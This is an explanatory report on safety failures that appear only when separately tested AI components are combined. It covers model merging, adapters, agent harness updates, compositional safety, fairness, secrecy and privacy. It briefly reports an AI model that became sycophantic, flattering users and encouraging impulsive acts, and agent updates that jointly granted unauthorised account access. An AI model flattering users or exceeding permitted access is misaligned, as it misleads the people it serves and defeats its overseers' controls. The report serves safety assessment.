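# Coherence failures in AI systems assembled from separately trained parts

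## How AI systems are assembled from parts, and what a coherence failure is

Many AI products consist of parts that different people built at different times. A firm's customer-service assistant, for instance, may combine a language model from another company, a search index of the firm's documents, a page of written instructions, stored notes from earlier conversations and a connection to the payments system. Each part was probably tested by its maker before release, but the people who combine the parts have to judge whether the whole system is safe to use. The first evidence they have is usually the test results for the individual parts.

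In this report, a component is any model, adapter, encoder, router, tool, prompt, memory store or agent that was made or tested separately from the system it joins. A coherence failure is a failure of the assembled system that did not appear in any component's own tests. The idea matters most to people writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If all the evidence in a safety case concerns individual components, it does not address coherence failures.

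### Ways of joining components

In *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, Chen, Ye and Wang (2025) survey compound AI systems, which join large language models to other components such as search tools, image encoders and agents. They write such a system as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C the set of other components and D the design that connects them. It is useful to separate D from the rest because two systems with the same models and tools can behave quite differently if they are connected differently. The definition leaves out parts joined inside a single model, such as merged weights, although people also make and test these parts separately and no other parts are joined as tightly.

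Model merging means combining the weights of several models (the numbers a network learns in training) into one model without further training. The simplest method is to average them, position by position. Another method adds task vectors to a base model. Fine-tuning is extra training for a narrower purpose, and a task vector is the fine-tuned model's weights minus those of the base model it started from. An engineer can add one task vector for coding and another for French to the same base to try to produce a model with both skills. Merging combines the models in the weights themselves, so no separate part remains to inspect afterwards. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), the most important condition for success is a common starting model, because fine-tuning moves the weights only a little and each internal unit keeps roughly the role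 it had. Two networks that began from different random weights may do the same job with their units in a different order, and averaging them then blends unrelated features. Merging collapse is a severe loss of ability after merging models that each worked well.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour. An operator can load or remove it without changing the base model's own weights, so it is easier to undo than a merge. But the adapter's maker trained it with one particular base model. If an operator loads two adapters at once, both act on the same internal representations, which are the lists of numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next.

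In a mixture of experts, each layer holds several sub-networks, called experts, and only some of them process a given token (a word or piece of a word). A router selects which. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, write the output of such a layer as

y = Σᵢ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is what expert i produces from the input x, and G(x)ᵢ is the router's weight for that expert. Most of those weights are zero, and the computer skips the experts concerned. The experts share internal representations: they take their input from the same earlier layer, and the next layer receives their outputs already blended. Some routers instead stand in front of whole models and send easy questions to a cheap one. Those models share only the text of the request.

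An encoder turns an image, a recording or a document into numbers. When engineers attach an image encoder to a language model, the encoder's output enters the model as token embeddings, the same kind of number lists that the model turns words into. So the two parts share an internal representation, and text-only tests of the language model cover only the embeddings that text can produce.

A pipeline is a looser arrangement, in which the output of one model or tool becomes the input of the next. The document search systems that Chen and colleagues describe work this way. A retriever cuts documents into chunks, finds the chunks whose number lists are closest to the question's, and passes them to the language model along with the question. Because the retriever passes only text to the model, either part is easy to replace, but nothing guarantees that the model will use the text as the retriever's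 designers intended.

Finally, Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government, concerns agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out their own actions towards goals that people set. Agents working together exchange text, but they may also share permission to use accounts, files and tools. An agent with a mistaken permission can move money, so the harm can go beyond the wrong answer that a mistaken sentence produces in a pipeline.

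### Coherence failures, inherited faults and compounding errors

A building's safety devices can each work as designed and still produce a coherence failure. Suppose a building has an electric door lock that stays shut when the power fails, so that a burglar can't open it by cutting a cable. It also has a fire alarm that switches off the mains, to keep an electrical fire from spreading. The lock and the alarm each pass their tests, but when a fire breaks out, the alarm cuts the power, the door stays locked, and the people inside cannot get out.

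If the lock had already jammed on the manufacturer's test bench and jams again in the building, the building has an inherited fault, which is a failure of the whole that one component already had before assembly. Compounding error is a separate problem, in which known component error rates accumulate along a chain of steps. If a smoke detector, a control panel and a siren each work 95 times in 100 and fail independently, the alarm will sound only about 86 times in 100, because 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857.

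The distinction matters because it helps the assembler decide where to look. They can find the jam by testing the lock better and predict the silent siren from the three error rates, but neither method finds the locked door. To find that, someone has to test the lock and the alarm together, or at least know what assumptions about the power supply each was built on.

The same question arises when a merged language model's refusal rate, the share of harmful requests it declines, is low. If one of the source models had already lost its refusals during fine-tuning, the fault is inherited, and testing that model would have caught it before the merge. If every source model refused reliably, the failure comes from combining them.

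Safety engineers have long argued that accidents can occur even when every component follows its specification. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws on the accident researcher Nancy Leveson, makes the same point about AI. It adds that treating a large model as a single component does not remove the interactions, since such a model combines many components, inputs and human choices. What counts as a component therefore depends partly on where someone drew the boundary for a test.

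### Two updates to one agent

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest small example of a coherence failure. It studies the harness, the material around a language model that turns it into an agent. The harness's memory holds the lasting information available to the agent, its prompts carry standing instructions, and its tools determine what the agent can do. In the systems studied, software keeps revising these parts based on experience.

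One agent has a rule that members of an authorised group may use the accounts on a certain list. At the start, Bob is not in the group and a particular bank account is not on the list. The first update changes the prompt to add Bob to the group, and the second changes the memory to add the account to the list. A reviewer who tests either update alone sees nothing wrong, because Bob still can't use the account. Once both updates are installed, the rule allows him to use it.

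| Bob in the group? | Account on the list? | Can Bob use the account? |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the rule works exactly as written. Access requires two conditions, and each update supplies one. Neither update affects access on its own, so adding up their separate effects would not have predicted the outcome, however carefully each was measured. A reviewer could have caught it by testing the second update on the live agent, with Bob already in the group, but only if the test included a request from Bob for the account. Zhang and colleagues point out that two updates can coexist harmlessly until a later task involves both.

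Bob's access is a failure only if the owner intended him not to have this account. If the owner wants every member of the group to use every account on the list, his access is correct. Neither update records the intention to exclude him, and many real permission systems also leave such intentions unrecorded.

A failure's interaction order is the smallest number of components that must be present together for it to appear. Bob's case has order two. If the harm were a money transfer, and the agent could not transfer money until a third update added a tool for it, the order would be three, and testing every pair of components would not reveal the failure. Bob's case is only an illustration, but Zhang and colleagues found 43 failures of order two and 18 of order three in experiments on agents.

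A single case like this disproves the general rule that safe parts make a safe whole. Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes the same point: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) goes much further, claiming that the pattern of connections between agents, rather than the properties of the agents, governs how the system behaves. That claim does not follow from the failure of the general rule. An agent that leaks passwords when it works alone will probably also leak them when it works alongside other agents, and testing that agent by itself is still the easiest way to find out.

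### Cases that are harder to classify

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One of them, a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, probably helped weaken the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check.

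This may be a coherence failure, but we can't rule out that one change made the model more flattering by itself, because OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for flattery. The changes "looked beneficial" because each scored well on other things. OpenAI also evaluated the combined model before launch, and the results looked good for the same reason. To call something a coherence failure, we need tests of the parts that measured the property that later went wrong.

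Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a similar problem in the company's coding agent. Anthropic had added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing showed no harm, but after release the instruction hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop with the instruction in place. This leaves open whether the instruction would have done harm without the other changes. In the same period, users also complained that the agent seemed less intelligent after Anthropic lowered its default amount of reasoning to make it faster. Anthropic's own tests had already shown slightly less intelligent results at the lower setting, so this problem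 was inherited from that setting rather than caused by a combination of parts.

Routing collapse is a different kind of borderline case. It occurs when the router of a mixture of experts sends nearly everything to a few experts and the others go unused. Shazeer and colleagues observed that this imbalance reinforces itself, because the favoured experts get more training and improve faster, so the router chooses them even more often. Routing collapse resembles a coherence failure in that the trouble lies in how the router and the experts affect each other. It is not a pure case, because in an ordinary mixture of experts engineers train the router and all the experts together from the start, and no expert ever has to pass a test of its own. The survey *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026) describes joint training as modern practice.

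A pure case would need separately trained experts, like those in *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025). Each owner of a private dataset trains one expert alongside an anchor model, a frozen model that all the owners share. Training against the anchor is supposed to keep the experts compatible, since no two private experts work together until they are joined in the final system.

### The ancestry in software engineering

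Programmers ran into this problem well before anyone merged language models. In *Architectural Mismatch*, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) describe trying to build a software design tool from four existing parts: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces, a system for broadcasting events between programs, and a generator for remote procedure calls, which let one program invoke another. All four had been used in several earlier projects and seemed to run without trouble in first tests. The team expected the work to take six months and one person-year, but it took two years and nearly five person-years, and the resulting tool was slow and hard to maintain.

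The pieces were not defective. Three of them were each written to run the program's main loop, and the loops were incompatible. The database was designed on the assumption that the tools using it would never cooperate, so it locked one tool out while another was working, but the system relied on tools handing work to each other. Garlan and colleagues called this problem architectural mismatch. It occurs when a part is built on assumptions about the structure of the system around it that conflict with the assumptions behind other parts, and these assumptions are rarely written down. One of their remedies was to make the assumptions explicit. An assume-guarantee contract does this strictly by stating what a component guarantees if its surroundings meet stated conditions. For example, the maker of the door lock might have promised a secure door provided that nothing cuts the power while people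 are inside.

*Feature Interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) reviews a similar problem in telephone networks, where developers build and test features such as call forwarding in isolation and then offer them on one network. Suppose Anna has blocked calls from her phone to Carl, and Ben forwards his calls to Carl when he is busy. If Anna calls Ben while he is busy, the network either connects her to Carl, which defeats her block, or does not, which defeats Ben's forwarding. The number of combinations to check grows rapidly with the number of features, and Calder and colleagues concluded that neither manual inspection nor simple testing could keep up.

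Telephone engineers could write down what call forwarding was supposed to do. Machine learning developers mostly can't do the same, because people use machine learning precisely where they cannot specify the desired behaviour in ordinary code. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 Google paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, states the consequence as a rule: "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If one input to a learned model changes, the model's use of all its other inputs may change as well. Even improving one model can make the whole system worse. For example, if three models vote on ten yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong on two questions but no two are wrong on the same one, the majority is always right. If the first model then improves so that it errs only once, but on a question the second model also gets wrong, the majority gets that question wrong, even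 though the other two models have not changed.

The rule is too strong if taken literally, because it would make every test of a part useless. Sculley and colleagues themselves suggest keeping models isolated where a problem divides naturally into sub-problems, but it is hard to tell when a problem does.

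## Deciding which safety properties can be checked part by part

An assessor who has test results for every part of a system needs to know which results carry over to the whole. Some time limits do. If three programs run one after another and each takes at most two seconds, the chain takes at most six, and nobody has to time the assembled system to know that. Harmlessness did not carry over in the case of Bob's bank account, where two updates that were harmless separately gave him access together. Computer scientists call a property compositional if its truth for the parts guarantees its truth for the whole. Whether a property is compositional often depends on how engineers connect the parts.

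### Capabilities that combine

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents may together be able to do something forbidden that neither can do alone. The proof treats a system as a set of capabilities, which are things it can do or obtain, such as searching for flights or reading a database. Rules describe how some capabilities lead to others. A rule S → T applies only when the system has every capability in the set S. The system then gains every capability in the set T and keeps those it already had.

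The closure of a starting set A, or cl(A), is everything the system can eventually reach from A. Computing it means firing every rule whose preconditions are all present, adding the results to the set, and repeating until nothing new appears. Spera's travel assistant starts with two capabilities, understanding the request and retrieving the customer's profile. Five rounds of rules give it ten more. The last is a discounted package, which requires a flight booking, a hotel booking and travel insurance.

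The assessor also lists the forbidden capabilities. A set is safe if its closure contains none of them. Spera's counterexample needs only three capabilities, u1, u2 and the forbidden f, and one rule, {u1, u2} → {f}:

- cl({u1}) = {u1}, which is safe
- cl({u2}) = {u2}, which is safe
- cl({u1, u2}) = {u1, u2, f}, which is unsafe

For instance, u1 might be reading patients' records, u2 posting to a public website, and f publishing those records on the website. An agent with only u1 has nowhere to publish the records, and an agent with only u2 has no records to publish.

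Engineers often draw dependencies as a graph of pairwise links, in which an arrow from u to v means that u alone is enough to obtain v. No such graph can reproduce this example. Neither u1 nor u2 reaches f alone, so the graph can have no path to f from either. But every path starts at a single node, so whatever u1 and u2 reach together, one of them already reaches alone. Spera concedes that one could add an artificial node for "u1 and u2 together", but that node would need the same joint rule, since it would have to switch on only when both were present.

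If every rule has a single precondition, parts that cannot reach a forbidden capability separately cannot reach it together either. An assessor can therefore look for rules whose preconditions come from different components, either directly or through other rules.

### The reach of the theorem

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Logicians have long studied rules with several preconditions, called Horn clauses, and security engineers have known for decades that combined privileges can allow actions that no single privilege allows. In a sequel, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), Spera translates the framework into Datalog, a logical language for querying databases, and calls the link between joint rules and Horn clauses "classical". The translation lets software update the analysis after a change instead of recomputing everything.

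The theorem shows that checking parts separately can miss a failure, but not how often that happens. Computing a closure also requires a complete list of rules. If the list contains {u1, u2} → {f}, the assessor can see the danger without the theorem. If that rule is missing, the computation will wrongly classify the combination as safe. Permissions and software interfaces may supply a complete list for conventional programs, but it is much harder to write down everything a language model might do with two tools.

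Spera's framework also leaves out protective parts. It assumes that a new capability can only add to what a system can reach, so removing a capability never makes a safe system unsafe. Real systems often contain a filter whose removal would make them unsafe.

Spera also analysed 900 trajectories (step-by-step records of tasks that use several tools) from two public collections. Of these, 383, or 42.6%, contained at least one step with joint preconditions. The share was 47.4% in one collection and 36.5% in the other, and results for two more collections were still pending. Most such steps are harmless, such as comparing package prices after searching for both flights and hotels, so these percentages don't measure how often agents behave unsafely. They do suggest that an assessor of a tool-using agent will usually find some joint rules to examine. Measuring how often those rules lead to harm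 requires experiments on agents, such as those of Zhang and colleagues.

Spera works at Minerva CQ and reports a provisional patent on the method, so prospective users have some reason to check the paper's larger claims. At least two of them fail. One is that capabilities bring diminishing returns, which Spera uses to guarantee that a simple step-by-step method of choosing them works well. In the three-node example, u1 and u2 each add one capability when starting from nothing, but together they add three, and diminishing returns would allow at most two.

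The other claim concerns minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe but become safe if any member is removed. An easy and fast way to recognise such a set is to compute its closure, then compute it again with each member left out in turn. Spera nevertheless classes the problem as coNP-complete, which would mean that nobody knows a fast general method for it. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can still take very long, because there may be a huge number of them. The three-node proof does not depend on either claim.

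### Fairness

Fairness can also disappear when fair parts are put together. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, mainly use a definition called individual fairness, under which people who are similar for the purpose of a decision must have similar chances. Let D(u, v) measure, from 0 to 1, how much two people differ for that purpose, and let p(u) and p(v) be their chances of a positive decision. A fair procedure satisfies

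|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v).

Suppose an employer and a grocery service compete for one advertising slot on a web page, and the grocery service wins whenever both bid. Dana and Erik are equally qualified for the job, so the employer bids for each of them with probability 0.8. Dana buys groceries online far more often, so the grocery service bids for her with probability 0.5 and for Erik with probability 0.1. Each advertiser is fair by the standard of its own task. But the job advertisement appears only when the employer bids and the grocery service does not, so Dana sees it with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and Erik with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

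If the employer won ties instead, the job advertisement would be shown fairly but the grocery advertisement would not. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks on which people differ, there are advertisers that are each fair alone but unfair under every tie-breaking rule when they compete. Their remedy is for the platform to pick one advertiser at random before anyone bids and let only that advertiser decide whether to show its advertisement. If the platform picks each advertiser half the time, Dana and Erik each have a 0.40 chance of seeing the job advertisement. Neither advertiser has to change its procedure, but the slot stays empty more often.

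Without such a remedy, an employer who tries to repair the result may hide the problem instead. Dwork and Ilvento describe an employer who notices that too few women see a job advertisement and starts bidding more for women. Sellers of household goods still outbid the employer for new mothers, so the extra advertisements go to other women. A comparison of men and women now looks fine, and the employer may be unable to see the gap for new mothers in its data, because the law may forbid collecting parental status.

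College admissions raise a different difficulty, since students care about getting at least one offer. Suppose two applicants differ by 0.1 in qualification, and each of two colleges admits the weaker one with probability 0.1 and the stronger with probability 0.2. Each college is fair on its own, but the chances of at least one offer are 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, a gap of 0.17, which is more than the definition allows.

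Dwork and Ilvento found that adding a fair college keeps the whole system fair if the existing colleges are fair taken together and give every applicant at least an even chance of an offer, and the new college also gives everyone at least an even chance. For example, if one applicant has a 0.5 chance at each of two colleges and another has a 0.6 chance at each, the gap between them is 0.10 at each college but 0.09 for getting at least one offer.

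A regulator who compares group averages can reach a different conclusion about fairness from one who compares individuals. Dwork and Ilvento consider one group of applicants who each have a 0.75 chance of acceptance, and another in which half are certain to get in and half have a chance of 0.5. Both groups average 0.75 on a single application. After two applications, the average chance of at least one acceptance is 0.9375 in the first group and 0.875 in the second. A gap has opened between the group averages, even though the gap between any two applicants with unequal chances has shrunk. An assessor therefore has to settle which definition of fairness the system must meet before asking whether fair parts make a fair system.

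### Secrecy

Security researchers worked on this problem in the 1980s for computers that handle both secret and unclassified data. A low-level user should learn nothing about what high-level users enter. One strict version of this requirement, deducibility security, requires that nothing a low-level user sees lets them rule out any sequence of secret inputs. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, McCullough (1988) examined whether joining secure systems produces a secure system. A later report, *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (McCullough, Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), contains a small counterexample.

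Machine A receives secret messages and sends secret messages of its own at unpredictable moments. At some point it outputs "stop", followed by "odd" or "even" according to how many secret messages it has received and sent in total. Low-level users see only these words. They can infer nothing about the secret messages A received, because A may always have sent one more of its own, which would have turned "odd" into "even". Machine B works the same way, except that it waits for a "stop" signal from elsewhere, and it is also secure by itself.

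An engineer then connects the machines so that each receives the secret messages the other sends, and A's "stop" also stops B. Both machines count every message between them, so their final words must match if no secret input comes from outside. If one machine outputs "odd" and the other "even", a low-level user knows that someone entered at least one secret message. The random messages hid the secret inputs when each machine had its own, but the connected machines count the same random messages, so comparing the two words cancels them out.

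McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, explains that a standard theory of composition covers properties that each run either has or lacks, such as never deleting a certain file. Secrecy depends on which other runs were possible, so an engineer could not tell from the log of one run whether machine A was secure. If A's designers removed its random messages, every remaining run would be one A could already have produced, but "odd" and "even" would now reveal something about the secret inputs.

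McLean compares several ways of joining systems. They can run side by side without a connection, or form a cascade, in which one system's output becomes the next one's input. With feedback, output also travels back. McLean shows that a related secrecy property, generalized noninterference, is preserved by the first two arrangements but not always by feedback. The property requires many possible runs that a low-level user cannot tell apart. Feedback can remove some of these runs, because each system's output has to be compatible with the other's at every step.

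Parts that leak nothing separately can leak once they are connected. McLean describes two machines that each output "nothing to cancel" half the time, whatever a malicious program does with the secret input. When the machines are connected with feedback, both output the phrase a quarter of the time if the program blocks secret inputs, and never if it floods the system with them. The program can therefore send a message to a low-level user by alternating between blocking and flooding. McLean puts the capacity of this channel at about 0.17 bits per symbol. At that rate, sending a 128-bit encryption key would take roughly 750 symbols.

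Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when systems are connected without feedback. In *How and why feedback composition fails*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1996) proved that feedback is the only kind of connection that can break generalized noninterference. But avoiding feedback is not enough for every definition of secrecy. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld found that two programs that meet a weaker condition, which several practical programming tools enforce, can be insecure when they simply run in parallel.

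McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, proposed a stricter property for each part, called restrictiveness. Among other things, it requires that a secret input followed immediately by an ordinary input have the same visible effect as the ordinary input alone. Machine B fails this test because a secret message just before "stop" changes the word that follows. Restrictive machines form a restrictive system even with feedback, so an assessor can verify them one at a time. However, the requirement is more complicated, and some machines that are secure in isolation will fail it.

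Agents that answer each other's messages have feedback, while a search pipeline that only passes text forward is closer to a cascade. This is a reason to check the agents more carefully, but it doesn't show that the pipeline preserves secrecy, because the theorems apply only to parts already proved to preserve it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists security guarantees for composed applications as an open problem and describes formal methods as still difficult to integrate with language models.

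### Privacy losses that add

Differential privacy is a limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. A randomised procedure M has a privacy loss of at most ε (epsilon) if, for any two datasets X and Y that differ in one person's record, and any set of results R,

P(M(X) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε × P(M(Y) ∈ R).

With ε = 0.5, one person's record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. Suppose a statistics office publishes two results about the same people, each with ε = 0.5 and independent random noise. The probability of a particular pair of results is the product of their separate probabilities. One person's record can raise each of these by a factor of at most e^0.5, so it can raise the product by a factor of at most e^0.5 × e^0.5 = e^1.0, and the combined ε is at most 1.0. *A tail of two densities* (2019) contains proofs of this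 and related composition theorems.

Such a bound is possible because the definition covers the worst case. It holds for every dataset and every result, so it applies whatever an observer has already learned from the first publication. A refusal rate is an average over the prompts in a test set, and it doesn't limit what a model does with other prompts or after someone changes its weights.

The noise in each publication also has to be generated independently. Suppose one office publishes a count plus a random number, and another publishes the same random number by itself. The second publication has a privacy loss of zero because the number doesn't depend on anyone's data, but subtracting it from the first publication reveals the exact count. Comparing the words of machines A and B worked in the same way.

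Even a valid sum can be too large to protect anyone. Twenty results at ε = 0.5 add up to 10, which allows one person's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 22,000. Someone therefore has to keep a running total that includes what other organisations publish about the same people. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is official guidance from the US standards agency NIST on judging such promises in practice.

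### Sorting properties before testing

For each property the system must have, an assessor can ask whether results for the parts are enough to support a conclusion about the whole. Sometimes the conclusion follows by simple arithmetic, and sometimes it follows from a theorem, provided that the theorem's conditions hold in the assembled system. If neither applies, the assessor has to test the whole system.

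| Property of the whole | How to establish it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Total privacy loss stays under a limit | Add the losses of the parts | Every release has fresh noise and enters the total |
| Few runs contain an error by any part | Add the parts' error rates | The rates come from inputs like those in the system |
| No forbidden capability is within reach | Check the parts, under a condition | No rule combines capabilities from different parts |
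| Secret inputs stay hidden (generalized noninterference) | Check the parts, under a condition | No output travels back to an earlier part |
| Similar people have similar chances of at least one acceptance | Check the parts, under a condition | Everyone has at least an even chance at each stage |
| Similar people have similar chances when parts compete for one slot | Test the whole | Results for people whom the other part also targets |
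| A merged model refuses harmful requests | Test the whole | Refusals after the merge |
| An attacker cannot get past several defences in turn | Test the whole | Long attacks that use the defences' weak points together |

Adding the parts' error rates gives an upper limit on the system's error rate, even when the errors are not independent. For the detector, control panel and siren that each fail 5 times in 100, the limit is 15 silent alarms in 100, compared with about 14 if the failures are independent. The sum covers only the parts' own errors, so it would not include the locked door.

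Assume-guarantee contracts belong with the conditional cases. *Position* (2026) proposes stacking three of them around an agent, so that each layer's guarantee satisfies the next layer's assumption. The work is then to check whether the assumptions hold in the system as built.

A design change can move a property from one group to another. The platform that picks an advertiser at random no longer needs a new fairness test for every pair of competitors, as long as each competitor is fair. A change can also have the opposite effect without anyone noticing. For example, one agent may send messages to a second agent and receive none back. If an engineer later gives them a shared memory store that both can read and write, the second agent can influence the first, and the condition about feedback no longer holds.

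## Merging model weights and predicting whether the merge will work

A team that merges a coding model with a French one gets a new model that nobody has tested. Before merging, the team can rule out some failures by checking where the two models came from. It may be able to predict others by comparing how each processes the same text.

### Five ways to merge

Write θ₀ for the base model's weights and τₜ for the task vector of task t, the change that fine-tuning made to those weights. Plain averaging of n models gives

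θ = θ₀ + (τ₁ + … + τₙ)/n.

When a team averages eight models, the merged model therefore keeps only an eighth of the change that each one learned.

Task arithmetic, the method of *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), replaces 1/n with a scale λ that the engineer chooses:

θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τₙ).

With λ = 1/n this is the same as averaging. An engineer can also subtract a task vector to remove unwanted behaviour, such as generating toxic text.

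SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, combines two models at a time. The straight line between two points on a globe passes below the surface, and in the same way the average of two lists of weights is usually shorter than either list. SLERP follows the arc instead. If Ω is the angle between weight lists a and b, the point a fraction t of the way from a to b is

[sin((1 − t)Ω)/sin Ω] a + [sin(tΩ)/sin Ω] b.

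When Ω is small, as it usually is for two models fine-tuned from one base, the result is almost the same as an average.

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, tried to stop task vectors from cancelling each other. Their method has three steps:

1. In each task vector, keep the largest values (by default the top 20%) and set the rest to zero.
2. At each position, add up the remaining values and note whether the total is positive or negative.
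3. Average only the non-zero values with that sign, then multiply the result by λ and add it to the base model.

The first step reduces performance very little. Eleven fine-tuned models performed about as well with only the top 20% of their changes as with all of them. The table shows averaging and TIES applied to two invented task vectors of three numbers each. TIES keeps the two largest values in each vector, and λ is 1.

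| Position | Coding | French | Average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.10 | −0.6 |

At position 3 the two models' changes have opposite signs, −0.6 for coding and 0.4 for French, so averaging them leaves only −0.1. TIES adds the two values, gets a negative total, and discards the French one. This keeps the coding change in full, but the merged value of −0.6 is further from the French model's 0.4 than the average is. The merged model can therefore do worse on the task whose value was discarded than it would under plain averaging.

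*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, which sets a random share p of each task vector's values to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p before another method merges the vectors. With p = 0.5, the coding model's 0.8 becomes either 0 or 1.6 with equal probability, so its expected value is still 0.8. Each output of a large layer is a sum over thousands of weights, so the random errors mostly cancel. Yu and colleagues could often drop 90% of the changes, and sometimes 99%, without much harm. This worked because ordinary fine-tuning had moved most weights by less than about 0.002. After continued pre-training, the changes could reach about 0.03, and DARE no longer worked.

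All five methods are available in the open-source toolkit that *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024) describes, so an engineer can easily try them in turn.

### Checking where the parts came from

All these methods assume that the parts share a base model. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, found that public adapters often break this assumption. An adapter's weight change is a task vector, and the paper proposes two checks before merging it. The base model named in the adapter's configuration file must exactly match the one the engineer is using, and the size of the weight change, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared values, must be above 1.0.

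Of six candidate adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, two failed. One was advertised for coding but had a size of only 0.02, so it did practically nothing. The other was publicly listed as compatible with Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named the older Llama 3. Its size was 46, compared with 1.1 to 16.6 for the four that passed.

Aharon and colleagues then measured the damage on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The base model solved 70.7% of them. After they added the four sound adapters at full strength, it solved 61.5%. Also adding the near-empty adapter made almost no difference (61.2%), but adding the one for Llama 3 instead lowered the score to 38.1%. In the set they first planned to use, the two defective adapters took the place of two sound ones, and the merge lost 21.7 points instead of 9.2. The paper's summary reports that this inflated the measured interference by about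 10 points, while the controlled comparison shows 12.4.

The adapter for Llama 3 may work well on Llama 3. If so, it is an example of what Garlan and colleagues called architectural mismatch, since its maker relied on an assumption that was stated incorrectly in the listing. A quick trial would probably not have exposed the mismatch, because on ten short prompts the adapter shifted the model's next-word probabilities by an amount within the range of the sound adapters.

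Aharon and colleagues also sampled 80 adapters from search results for Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Mistral 7B, and only six passed both checks. Most of the adapters that failed were made for another version of the model and may work with that version. The figure therefore measures the risk of picking an adapter from search results rather than how many public adapters are broken.

A third precaution is to test each adapter alone on the abilities that the merged model must keep. On GSM8K, the maths adapter alone lowered the score by 4.7 points and the general language adapter by 5.3. These losses add up to 10.0 points, close to the 10.5 lost by the merge of all four adapters in the paper's main experiment. Most of the merged model's loss therefore seems to come from the individual adapters, and testing them alone could have predicted it. On the coding test HumanEval, however, the score fell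 from 62.8% to 44.5% after the merge, while the coding adapter alone had lowered it by only 3 points. Aharon and colleagues did not report coding scores for the other three adapters alone, so we can't tell how much of that loss came from combining them.

Scaling the changes down helped a great deal. Task arithmetic with λ = 0.5 scored 70.5% on the maths problems and 56.1% on coding. TIES did about as well, while DARE's results were close to those from adding the changes at full strength.

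### How often sound models fail together

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged specialists that each did well on their own task. They fine-tuned eight base models from the Llama, Qwen and T5 families, the largest with 14 billion weights, separately on eight language tasks from the GLUE benchmark. They then merged each base model's eight specialists with each of the five methods. They also drew 64 adapters from Lots-of-LoRAs, a research collection trained on Mistral 7B, and merged 25 random groups of eight by averaging, task arithmetic and TIES. These adapters share a base, so a version mismatch is unlikely to explain what went wrong.

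The study measures merging loss, which compares the merged model's score P on a task with the score of that task's specialist:

L = (P_merged / P_specialist − 1) × 100%.

For example, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases scored 88.0%. A model made by averaging the weights of eight such specialists scored 74.0% on the same task, a relative loss of 15.9%.

In two thirds of the 25 adapter groups, performance on at least one task fell by more than 30% after merging. Only one group stayed within 10% of the specialists' performance on every task. On GLUE, the average loss over the eight tasks ranged from 13% to 66%, depending on the base model and the method. These are coherence failures because each specialist had passed a test of the ability that the merged model lost.

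Cao and colleagues then tested whether the losses depended on the task or on the merging method. They reported p-values, which give the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the factor had no effect. On GLUE, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ for the task and 0.575 for the method. On the adapters, it was about 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the task and 0.987 for the method. They concluded that incompatible tasks cause collapse and that the merging method hardly matters.

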